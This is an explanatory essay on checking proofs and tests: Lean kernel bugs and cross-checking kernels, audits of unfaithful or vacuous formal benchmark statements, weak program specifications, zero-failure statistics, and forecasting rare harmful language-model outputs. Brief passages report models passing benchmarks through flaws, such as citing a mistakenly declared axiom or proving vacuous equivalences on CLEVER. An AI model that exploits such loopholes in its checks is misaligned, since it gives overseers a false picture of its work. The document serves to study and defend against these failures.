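The even numbers are the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. The system then proves that such a set exists, and the kernel checks the proof like any other. A bug in the code that builds these definitions may produce a proof that the kernel rejects, but it can't add a contradiction. Lean's kernel instead has inductive types built in, so a mistake in its rules for them can make false statements provable.

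Lean's history gives this argument some support. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on verifying a Lean checker, reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. For Lean 4, the developers added features to make the kernel faster, including arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections, and some soundness bugs followed. The July file exploited two of these features, nested types in one program and projections in the other. However, Lean 3's clean record may make it look safer than it was, because nobody had the AI tools of 2026 to attack it with.

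Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers. They need a stored copy of the complete proof, called a *proof object*, which can take up a lot of memory. Isabelle doesn't need one because it uses a design called LCF, in which the programming language ensures that only the kernel's rules can create a value of type "theorem". Once a step has passed, the system can discard the record of how it was done. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) defends this design as an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion, the principle that a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small independent program can check.

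Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and the July file had fooled both kinds of program. Two days later, de Moura reported in his postmortem that nanoda caught all of the mistakes Selsam's search had found in the Lean kernel, which is close to a counterexample. This shows that nanoda and the kernel often fail on different proofs. But because people were deliberately looking for these faults, it doesn't show that nanoda has ever exposed a false theorem that mathematicians believed.

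A second checker doesn't always reject an invalid proof that Lean's official kernel accepts. nanoda also accepted the bogus proof that exploited undecided propositions, although Lean's developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it. In the case of the July bug, lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel, whose code for inductive types it had ported, while nanoda handled these types correctly. How much a second checker adds therefore depends on which parts of its code are independent, and running three checkers is safer than running two.

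De Moura also rejects a proposal to prevent such attacks by restricting metaprogramming, because an attacker could still write a proof file directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions by itself. In De Moura's view, a main advantage of proof objects is that the kernel can do this in its own process, separate from untrusted code.

Paulson's case for a smaller kernel is stronger than the case against independent checkers. A smaller kernel has less code in which bugs can go unnoticed, and an independent checker limits the damage from those that remain, so a proof assistant can benefit from both. Lean's developers seem to agree, since they are now simplifying the kernel's logic and adding more checkers.

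### Kernels with a proof of their own

A list of invalid proofs will never be complete, so Lean's developers have also tried to prove that a kernel accepts no contradictions. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced con-leche, the first such kernel written in Lean. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the collection has a *model* in set theory, meaning a set of mathematical objects that makes all of it true. No model can make False true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False.

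This covers every input, including nested types with unused parameters and whatever nobody has thought of yet. The Arena's 97 invalid proofs can't offer that. However, the theorem has limits:

- It assumes that the set theory is consistent, which most mathematicians accept.
- It is about con-leche's code as written in Lean. The compiler that turns the code into a running program could introduce a fault, and so could the library for large numbers.
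- The official Lean kernel checked the proof, so a bug there could in principle have let a faulty proof through. The Arena reduces this worry somewhat. It includes a large test named con-leche, apparently the kernel's own code and proofs, and nanoda accepts it too.
- It doesn't promise that con-leche accepts valid proofs. The always-reject checker meets the same standard, because it never accepts anything that would need a model.

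Because of the last limit, a verified kernel still needs positive controls. con-leche accepted 144 of the Arena's 150 valid proofs and declined the other six, so it is useful as well as safe.

To guard against faults in Lean's compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second kernel, con-ron, written in Rust, and then proved that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A compiler fault would have to affect both languages in the same way to let the same bad proof past both kernels, which de Moura considers very unlikely. Because the kernels share a design, con-ron gives little protection against a mistake in the consistency theorem.

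The command "lake check --paranoid" now runs the official Lean kernel and four others on a user's project. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when its memory is corrupted instead of silently returning a wrong answer. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree, since a disagreement means at least one has a fault or lacks a feature.

This kind of checking may become harder as libraries grow. One recent Lean project has more than 50 million lines, about twenty times as many as Mathlib, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura says the current method for external kernels doesn't scale to that size because the kernels can't yet recheck only the parts that have changed.

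## Checking that a valid proof proves what was meant

Mathematicians usually start from a claim in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate it into Lean or a similar language before a kernel can check a proof of it. This translation is called *formalization*. If it is wrong, even a bug-free kernel can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same as the original claim.

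### Three versions of one theorem

Suppose someone wants to formalize the fact that a number's smallest divisor above 1 is always prime. For 35, that divisor is 5. A faithful version in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem smallest_divisor (n p : ℕ)
    (h1 : 1 < p)
    (h2 : p ∣ n)
    (h3 : ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ d ∣ n) :
    p.Prime
```

Lines h1 to h3 are assumptions about two natural numbers, n and p: p is greater than 1, p divides n, and no number d between 1 and p divides n. The last line is the conclusion that p is prime.

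A *weakened* version keeps the assumptions but concludes only that p is 2 or odd. This is true and easy to prove, but it is much weaker than the original claim, since 9 is also odd.

Deleting "1 < d →" from h3 makes the theorem *vacuous*. The assumption then requires that no number below p divides n. But 1 divides every number, and 1 is less than p by h1, so no n and p can satisfy all three assumptions. The theorem would therefore be just as provable with the conclusion "p is not prime".

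Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report almost the same mistake in an early version of a problem from CombiBench, a benchmark for AI systems that write Lean proofs. The formal version defined a sequence's shortest period by requiring that no smaller number be a period, but it did not exclude 0, which Lean counted as a period of every sequence.

Six checks can expose mistakes like these:

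| Check | Weakened version | Vacuous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the statement and its definitions | A careful reader notices | A careful reader notices |
| 2. List the axioms | Misses it | Misses it |
| 3. Show that the assumptions can hold together | Misses it | Finds it |
| 4. Try to prove the negation | Misses it | Misses it |
| 5. Replace the conclusion with an opaque one | Misses it | Finds it with some proofs |
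| 6. Change the statement and try the proof again | May find it | May find it |

### Definitions and axioms

Lean defines some familiar symbols differently from ordinary mathematics. Dividing by zero gives 0, the square root of −1 is 0 in the real numbers, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. The statement "n − 1 < n for every natural number n" is therefore false in Lean, because 0 − 1 is 0. Lean can also turn a mistyped variable name into a new variable without warning, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching that feature off.

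Judging whether a difference matters takes some mathematics. One of their examples is a textbook exercise on linear maps between vector spaces, which assumes that the first space has finite dimension. The Lean version leaves out this condition, which they call essential. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's main library does, so the formal statement is true and more general than the exercise.

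Language models can help with the reading. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a method called back-translation, in which one model sees only the Lean code, without comments, and translates it into English. A second model compares the translation with the source. Hiding the comments stops the first model from repeating what the code was supposed to mean.

The next check is the command "#print axioms", which lists every axiom a Lean proof depends on. Most Lean mathematics needs at most three standard axioms, and any others need an explanation. The axiom sorryAx means that part of the proof is missing, and Lean.ofReduceBool means that the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. If a benchmark author mistakenly declares the problem itself as an axiom, a model can "solve" the problem by citing that axiom.

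### Can the assumptions hold together?

The surest way to rule out vacuity is to give one example that satisfies every assumption. For the faithful divisor theorem, n = 15 and p = 3 work, and Lean can check them.

Hardware engineers met this problem long before AI models wrote proofs. They use programs called model checkers to verify that a chip design satisfies formulas such as "every request eventually gets a reply". A design that never sends a request satisfies this formula vacuously. In 1997, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published a method for detecting such cases automatically. In their experience, about 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the chip's surroundings.

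An example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions can be hard to find. Mathematicians have proved many theorems about odd perfect numbers, although nobody knows whether any exist. The alternative is to ask a prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. If it finds one, the theorem is vacuous, but a failed search doesn't show that the assumptions are consistent, because the prover may have missed a contradiction.

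### Proving the negation

If a statement is false as written, one counterexample proves its negation. An example comes from ProverBench, another of the benchmarks that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited. The problem is to solve x² + y² − 1 = 4xy in whole numbers. With u = y − 2x, the equation becomes u² − 3x² = 1. The Lean statement claims that every solution satisfies:

x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

The formal statement has at least three mistakes. The source had swapped x and u, the formalization never defined u as y − 2x, and it stated the result for every n instead of for some n. The statement fails for x = 0 and y = 1. These values solve the equation and give u = 1, so with n = 0 the statement implies that √3 = 1.

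Mei and Douglas automated this kind of test by evaluating formulas at sample points. One formal statement they tested faithfully translated a false claim. It asserted that for any suitable function f there is a constant C such that, for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1, a certain error is at most C|z|^(m+1). For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the error is |z|, so the claim requires |z| ≤ C|z|², or C ≥ 1/|z| for nonzero z. No constant can satisfy this as z approaches 0. Every language-model judge they tried had accepted the statement.

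On that dataset, the numerical test flagged 41 statements that had been labeled "correct", and expert reviewers found a fault in each. Most of the faults were in the original mathematics. The test works only for statements that a computer can evaluate, and it can't find a weakened or vacuous theorem, because neither has a counterexample.

### Replacing the conclusion

In the fifth check, a program replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque one, a new statement for which Lean has no usable definition or facts, and runs the same proof again. A genuine proof should fail, because the assumptions have nothing to do with the new conclusion. If the proof still compiles, it probably derived a contradiction from the assumptions, since anything follows from a contradiction.

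Mei and Douglas added this check because of formula 7.13.5 in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a reference work from the US standards agency. The formula describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics. Each zero is a complex number x + iy. The DLMF orders the zeros with positive x and y by absolute value (distance from 0) and gives approximations for x and y far along the list.

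The Lean version assumed that the list contained every such zero and that x increased from each entry to the next. These assumptions contradict each other:

1. Far along the DLMF's list, x is large and y is close to 0.
2. If x + iy is a zero, so is its mirror image, y + ix.
3. There are therefore zeros whose real part is as close to 0 as anyone likes.
4. Whatever zero comes first in the Lean list, another has a smaller real part. It must be in the list somewhere, but every later entry has a larger real part.

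The proof compiled, the back-translation looked right, the judge called the statement faithful, and every other method in the comparison accepted it. Only the opaque-conclusion check exposed the contradiction. This is weaker evidence for the check than it seems, because people had already found the contradiction by reviewing the proof, and the check was developed in response.

Ordering the zeros by absolute value, as the DLMF does, would not be enough to repair the statement. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a strictly increasing list can't contain both. The statement would also have to exclude the mirror images, for example by listing only zeros with x larger than y. A corrected statement therefore needs the same checks as the original.

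The opaque-conclusion check can also miss a vacuous theorem, because it tests only one proof. The vacuous divisor theorem has a stronger assumption than the faithful one, so a slightly adapted version of an ordinary proof of the faithful theorem proves it too. That proof derives that p is prime, so it would fail with an opaque conclusion even though the assumptions are contradictory. Looking for an example that satisfies the assumptions doesn't have this weakness.

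Combining all these checks catches more wrong statements but also flags more correct ones. On 471 statements about special functions, Mei and Douglas's full method accepted 105, of which 5 (4.8%) were wrong. GPT-5.5 as the only judge accepted 178, of which 28 (15.7%) were wrong. However, the full method flagged 45% of the correct statements, while GPT-5.5 flagged 18%. That may be acceptable if someone has time to review the flagged statements.

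### Changing the statement

The last check applies mutation testing to the theorem. One useful change is to delete an assumption and rerun the proof. The faithful divisor theorem needs the assumption that p divides n. Without it, the theorem is false, because n = 5 and p = 4 satisfy the other assumptions but 4 isn't prime. The vacuous version can be proved from h1 and h3 alone, so its proof may still compile after the deletion, which should make a reader suspicious.

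Another change is to strengthen the conclusion, for example by replacing "p is 2 or odd" with "p is prime". If the theorem is still provable, the original conclusion was weaker than it needed to be, but a person has to judge whether it was also weaker than intended.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) use mutation in a related way in *The Faithfulness Gap*. Their program alters the English claim, for example by dropping an assumption. A language model then suggests consequences that should follow from the original claim but not from the altered one, and a prover tests whether they follow from the Lean statement. On their own benchmark, this method caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, while a language-model judge caught 63.3%.

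However, their definition of faithfulness as provable equivalence has a logical problem. Any two proved theorems are provably equivalent, since each can be proved without using the other, so the weakened divisor theorem counts as equivalent to the faithful one. The method can still work in practice because the prover has only 30 seconds for each question, which is often too short to prove a hard consequence from scratch. The method should therefore be less reliable for easy theorems.

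AI provers sometimes expose weakened statements by accident. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how an AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of Paul Erdős's problems. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is a good reason to reread the statement.

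### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five popular Lean benchmarks. The checkers produced 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems, but the versions overlap, so neither figure is a count of distinct problems.

Most of the findings are only warnings. A checker might report a division whose divisor it can't prove to be nonzero, even if the problem guarantees this in some other way. The checkers certified 398 findings mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions. Half of these, 199, were axioms in ProverBench, and the other 199 amount to about 2% of the problems.

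That 2% greatly understates how many statements are unfaithful. In the original version of ProofNet, one of the five benchmarks, the checkers certified only 5 faults. Another audit, *Ground False*, whose verdicts Mei and Douglas used as labels, classified 204 of 367 ProofNet statements as incorrect. Most unfaithful statements are neither false nor vacuous, so a checker that looks for contradictions and counterexamples can't detect them.

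Language models find more faults but raise many false alarms. On 92 problems chosen for their known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

The faults raise some scores and lower others, as they do in coding benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 impossible problems and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Repairing weakened statements in ProofNet lowered the provers' scores, because the weakened versions were easier.

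### Five faults that compiled

Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a system to judge whether the theorems in a paper are new. A language model first translated each theorem into Lean, and the system initially counted any file that compiled as a success. Porto kept adding safeguards, but new kinds of bad translation got past them:

1. An empty file. All five translations in the first run were empty. Porto then required at least one definition or theorem.
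2. An empty definition. A congruent number is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all fractions or whole numbers, but the file defined every number as congruent. Porto changed the instructions to discourage such definitions.
3. A correct definition without a theorem. The model now defined congruent numbers properly but left out the statement about them.
4. A definition containing the placeholder "sorry".
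5. Half a theorem. The original was an "if and only if" statement, and the translation included only one direction.

Listing the axioms each definition depends on would have caught the fourth fault. The fifth is harder to detect automatically because the remaining half is itself a valid theorem.

Porto later took seven translations that had compiled, compared them with the original papers, and found that only four were faithful. The sample is too small to estimate a general rate. The four faithful translations also came from the papers that Porto had used to choose the model, which may have made the model look better than it was. Porto concludes that human review is unavoidable, because compiling shows only that a file is coherent.

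### A theorem with 17 assumptions

Recent research often depends on results that nobody has formalized yet. One case is work on the LeBrun–Salamon conjecture, which holds that the only complete positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds, a class of curved spaces, are the known examples, called Wolf spaces. In *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*, Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture in those dimensions and partly formalized the proof in Lean, assuming at most 17 results from the literature.

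These 17 results appear as explicit assumptions in the statement of the formal theorem, so a reader can check each one. A translation error in one of them could make it contradict the others, which would make the theorem vacuous. A reader can rule this out by confirming that each of the 17 is a faithful copy of a correct published result, because true statements can't contradict each other. It would also help to prove in Lean that a Wolf space satisfies the formal definition of these manifolds, since a mistake in the definition could exclude every real example.

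Daura Serrano and colleagues describe the Lean formalization as an additional check and discuss its scope and reliability in an appendix. They also checked all the arguments themselves, so their result doesn't depend on the formalization alone.

Their paper also shows why a vacuity alarm can be harmless. One of its theorems is that the symmetries of the smallest possible counterexample to the conjecture have at most three dimensions. A separate argument shows that, in the dimensions covered, those symmetries must have more than three dimensions, so no such counterexample exists there. The first theorem therefore has no examples in those dimensions, as expected in a proof by contradiction.

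### Programs with weak specifications

A proof that a program is correct depends in the same way on the program's *specification*. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification has preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. If the postconditions allow too much, the verifier will accept a wrong program.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives the example of a program that should return the elements two arrays have in common. The postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both arrays. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The specification must also require every element the arrays share to appear in the result.

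Their tool, MutDafny, finds such gaps by changing the program and running the verifier on each mutant. If a mutant still verifies, the specification may be too weak. The tool has 40 mutation operators, 10 of them based on mistakes that Dafny programmers had made and fixed. It generated 118,458 mutants from 794 programs, and the average specification rejected 82% of its program's mutants.

Amaral and colleagues reviewed 284 surviving mutants from 24 files, which took one person eight hours. Most were harmless, with 157 equivalent to the original program. Another 50 were unclear, and the remaining 77 pointed to five weak specifications. One of these, for a function that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a function that left the tree unchanged would have passed.

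Testers can also mutate the specification instead of the program. Amaral and colleagues describe an earlier tool, IronSpec, that makes a specification stricter and checks whether the program still verifies. If it does, the original specification may omit properties that the program has. IronSpec found two faults this way in 14 Dafny methods.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, replace the mutation score with evidence that anyone can recheck. They classify a specification by how many outputs it allows:

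| Specification | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | There is at least one valid input, and each allows exactly one output |
| Weak | Some valid input allows more than one output |
| Vacuous | There are no valid inputs |
| Infeasible | Some valid input allows no output |

To show that a specification is strong, DafnyCert calls the program twice with the same input and has Dafny try to prove that the outputs match. Dafny can use only the specification, not the program's code, so it succeeds only if the specification permits a single answer. To detect a vacuous specification, the tool has Dafny try to prove "false" from the same assumptions. If Dafny fails, the assumptions may still be contradictory.

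To show that a specification is weak, the tool must find a second program that also verifies and an input on which the two programs differ. For example, one program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative. A mutant that always returns 0 therefore also verifies, although the original returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

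Silva and colleagues found that 3,323 of 3,910 specifications (85%) were weak. Most came from a benchmark whose builders had asked a language model for both a strong and a weak specification of each problem, so the 85% isn't an error rate. More worryingly, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in the benchmark's single-method files were weak.

Weak specifications are sometimes intentional. For example, a route planner's specification may allow any of several equally short routes. A strong specification can also be wrong. One that required the ladder program to always return 0 would allow exactly one output, so DafnyCert would classify it as strong.

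Other mistakes make a specification impossible to satisfy. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which AI models write Lean specifications and programs and prove the programs correct. They found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors accepted every finding. In 15 cases, the specification used "and" where it needed "if". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list if the list isn't empty. If the specification instead says that the list isn't empty and the function returns its largest number, no program can satisfy it when given an empty list.

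CLEVER accepts a model's specification if the model proves it equivalent to the reference, meaning that any program satisfying one also satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either specification, the two are vacuously equivalent, and Claude Opus 4.6 proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a program that satisfies each specification, which would serve as a positive control.

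Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the others, mostly because a specification that requires too little is easy to satisfy. Comparing specifications with each other exposed far more of the errors.

### Bugs outside the proof

A specification can be correct but leave out something users rely on. Silva and colleagues describe a study of IronFleet, a verified system that keeps several computers in agreement. If a reply gets lost, a user's computer may send the same request again, and the system should carry it out only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. When the researchers removed the protection with a small change, the program still passed verification, even though it could now carry out a repeated request, such as a bank transfer, twice.

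Other bugs lie in code that the proof doesn't cover. In 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a file compression library with machine-checked proofs, by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. He found two bugs. One was in the code that reads archive files, which had no proofs. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. Neither contradicted lean-zip's theorems, which covered only the compression itself and assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

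## What can be inferred from zero failures

A system that fails once in 1,000 uses will pass all 100 random tests about 90% of the time, so zero failures doesn't mean the failure rate is zero. It does rule out high failure rates, and running more tests without a failure rules out lower ones.

Suppose each case has the same probability p of failing, whatever happens in the other cases. The chance that n cases all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. By convention, testers reject any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

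(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small.

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens plans for editing human genomes and refuses dangerous ones. The software refused none of the 288 legitimate plans used as negative controls, which bounds its false-alarm rate at about 1%. With no refusals among only five plans, the bound would have been 45%.

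| Cases with no failures | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 288 | 1.03% | 1.04% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 clean results, so the 288 plans fall just short, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge.

The chance that the true failure rate is below the bound depends on what the team believed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. It is about 95% for someone who began by thinking that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. But after 288 clean results, the same person should give only about a 50% chance that the next 288 will all be clean.

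### What the bound assumes

The calculation treats the tests as a random sample of the cases that the system will meet in service. It also assumes that the oracle notices every failure, that the results are independent and that nobody has changed the system since the tests. The bound can be far too low if one of these assumptions is false:

| What goes wrong | Clean results | Bound from the formula | Corrected bound |
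|---|---|---|---|
| The tests never sample 5% of use | 3,000 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| The oracle notices half of the failures | 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| The prompts come from 10 templates | 500 | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Suppose all the test requests are in English, but 5% of users' requests are in other languages. The 3,000 passes bound the failure rate for English requests at 0.1%. The system could still fail on every non-English request, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 5.1%. A million passes in English would lower this only to 5.0%. A test set that includes every kind of request can also mislead if the proportions are wrong, as happened with the detector whose false-alarm rate rose almost tenfold with a different mix of controls.

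If the oracle notices only half of the failures, the tests' 0.1% bound applies only to noticed failures, so the true rate could be as high as 0.2%. This assumes that the oracle misses failures at random. If it always misses one kind of failure, as the holding-pattern tests missed a wrong position, a run with no noticed failures puts no upper limit on the rate of that kind.

A bound also applies only to the version the team tested. After programmers fix a fault, passing the tests that exposed it is weak evidence about other faults, as with the repaired Lean kernel. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any size. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be running the software for a long time without seeing a failure. The cautious course is to restart the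 count on fresh cases after every change.

### Effective sample size

Of the 288 genome plans, 280 switched off a single gene and differed only in the gene's name. Another seven differed only in the length of DNA to delete. Ali and colleagues therefore say that the number of independent cases is closer to 3 than to 288. Zero failures in three cases gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate, which they report next to the 1.03% for 288 cases. The 63% is probably too pessimistic, because the software looks up each gene, so changing the name does test something.

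A standard formula covers the cases in between. If n cases come in groups of m, then:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation within a group. It is 0 if the cases in a group fail independently of each other, and 1 if they always pass or fail together.

Suppose a tester writes 10 templates, generates 50 prompts from each, and gets 500 passes. If the correlation between results from the same template (ρ) is 0.2, the 500 prompts are equivalent to 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 46, independent prompts. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then 6.3% instead of 0.6%.

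To see why it rises so much, imagine that 26% of all possible templates trigger a fault, and that a quarter of the prompts from those templates fail. The overall failure rate is 6.5%, and the correlation is about 0.2. Ten random templates will all avoid the fault about 5% of the time (0.74^10), and then all 500 prompts pass. Generating more prompts from the same ten templates would hardly help:

| Prompts | Templates | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
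|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 46 | 6.3% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 50 | 5.9% |
| 500 | 100 | 278 | 1.1% |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.6% |

The formula is only approximate for a run with no failures, because statisticians derived it for averages. A larger practical problem is that a tester can't estimate ρ from such a run and has to take the value from similar tests that did produce failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks, reports correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between different versions of the same task. At 0.09, the 500 prompts would count as 92 independent ones, and the bound would be 3.2%.

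### Why a hand-picked set has no bound

These corrections don't help when somebody chose the cases by hand. Suppose a program fails on 10% of the inputs it will receive in use, and every failing input contains a negative number. The chance that 100 inputs drawn at random from those it will receive all pass is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. But if the tester never thinks to include negative numbers, every hand-written input will pass, whether there are 100 or 100,000. The chance of a clean run then depends on which inputs the tester thinks of, and the formula doesn't account for that.

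The 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena aren't a random sample, so a perfect score on them doesn't bound a kernel's false-acceptance rate at 3%. The 288 genome plans weren't a random sample of what researchers submit either. The screening software always gives the same answer to the same plan, so its refusal rate on those plans is exactly zero, but its rate on other plans is unknown. Ali and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for real use.

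Hand-picked cases can still be excellent evidence. An expert who knows where programs usually break may find a fault in an hour that random tests would take years to hit. If the expert finds nothing, the team has good reason to be more confident, but has to judge how much more. A team that also needs a numerical measure of confidence can add a random sample of cases from its logs.

### Very low failure rates

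Even a perfect random sample can't establish some of the failure rates that engineers need. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, they would have to test for three times as long without a failure.

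Requiring no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is less absurd than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

One possible shortcut is a *reliability growth model*. A program fails less often as programmers fix its bugs, and the model extrapolates that trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough for the aircraft requirement, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

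Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because frequent faults show up first, and each fix leaves rarer ones behind. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

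The limit is much less severe for a system that handles few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing for the same requirement, while one with a single input a month needs only 16 days. Flight control software, like the first system, receives inputs frequently.

Computers have since made long simulated tests much easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle is completely trustworthy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the oracle is broken and passes everything. A faulty system has at least a 1% chance of passing a run of any length, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a sound system can never exceed 100.

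Some writers have credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The two reply that they never proposed one, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also notes how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

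### Estimating what a sample has missed

A random sample contains some information about the cases it missed. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the kinds of case that appear exactly once:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of cases)

Suppose a company takes 3,000 random requests from its logs and sorts them into kinds, and 150 of the kinds appear only once. The company can estimate that about 5% of future requests will be of a kind that isn't in the sample. This is because if it set aside each request in turn and looked for another of the same kind among the remaining 2,999, it would find none for 150 of the 3,000 requests, or 5%.

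If the company ran all 3,000 requests and found no failures, it could use the zero-failure bound of 0.1%. But if it instead wrote one test for each kind of request, the bound wouldn't apply, because the tests wouldn't be a random sample of use. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful in that case because it gives the share of future requests that no test represents. It depends on how finely the company sorts the requests, and it doesn't account for kinds that the logs systematically leave out.

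Software testers use the same estimate in *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, usually to make it crash. They can treat each path through the code as a kind. Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs without a crash, and 20 paths have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 20 in a million. If crashes can happen only on new paths, the chance that the next input causes a crash is no higher than that.

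For independent inputs, the zero-failure bound is tighter, at 3 in a million, so the estimate mainly helps testers decide whether more fuzzing is likely to reach anything new. Crashes can also happen on paths already tested, because a path can fail on one input and not another, as in the faulty median function.

Many fuzzers also deliberately break the independence assumption by building new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so their chance of finding a fault changes as they run. Marcel Böhme and colleagues showed in 2021 that estimates designed for independent inputs substantially understate the remaining risk for these fuzzers. Any estimate of this risk describes the inputs the fuzzer generates, which may be very different from what users enter.

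### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a harmless answer in a test may produce a harmful one later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to get more information from tests that pass. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Their method has four steps:

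1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries that the model will meet in service.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, either by calculating the model's probability of giving a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line to how they rise with the number of queries.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in service.

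The line is straight only on a special scale. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query, then −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

The first two rows come from a test of 1,000 queries, and the last two are forecasts. If the tester sampled only one answer per query, all 1,000 answers could easily be harmless and give no sign of the 37%.

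Jones and colleagues first forecast whether Claude models would give harmful information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They compared their method, which fits only the ten worst queries, with a simpler one that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries. Their forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for the simpler method.

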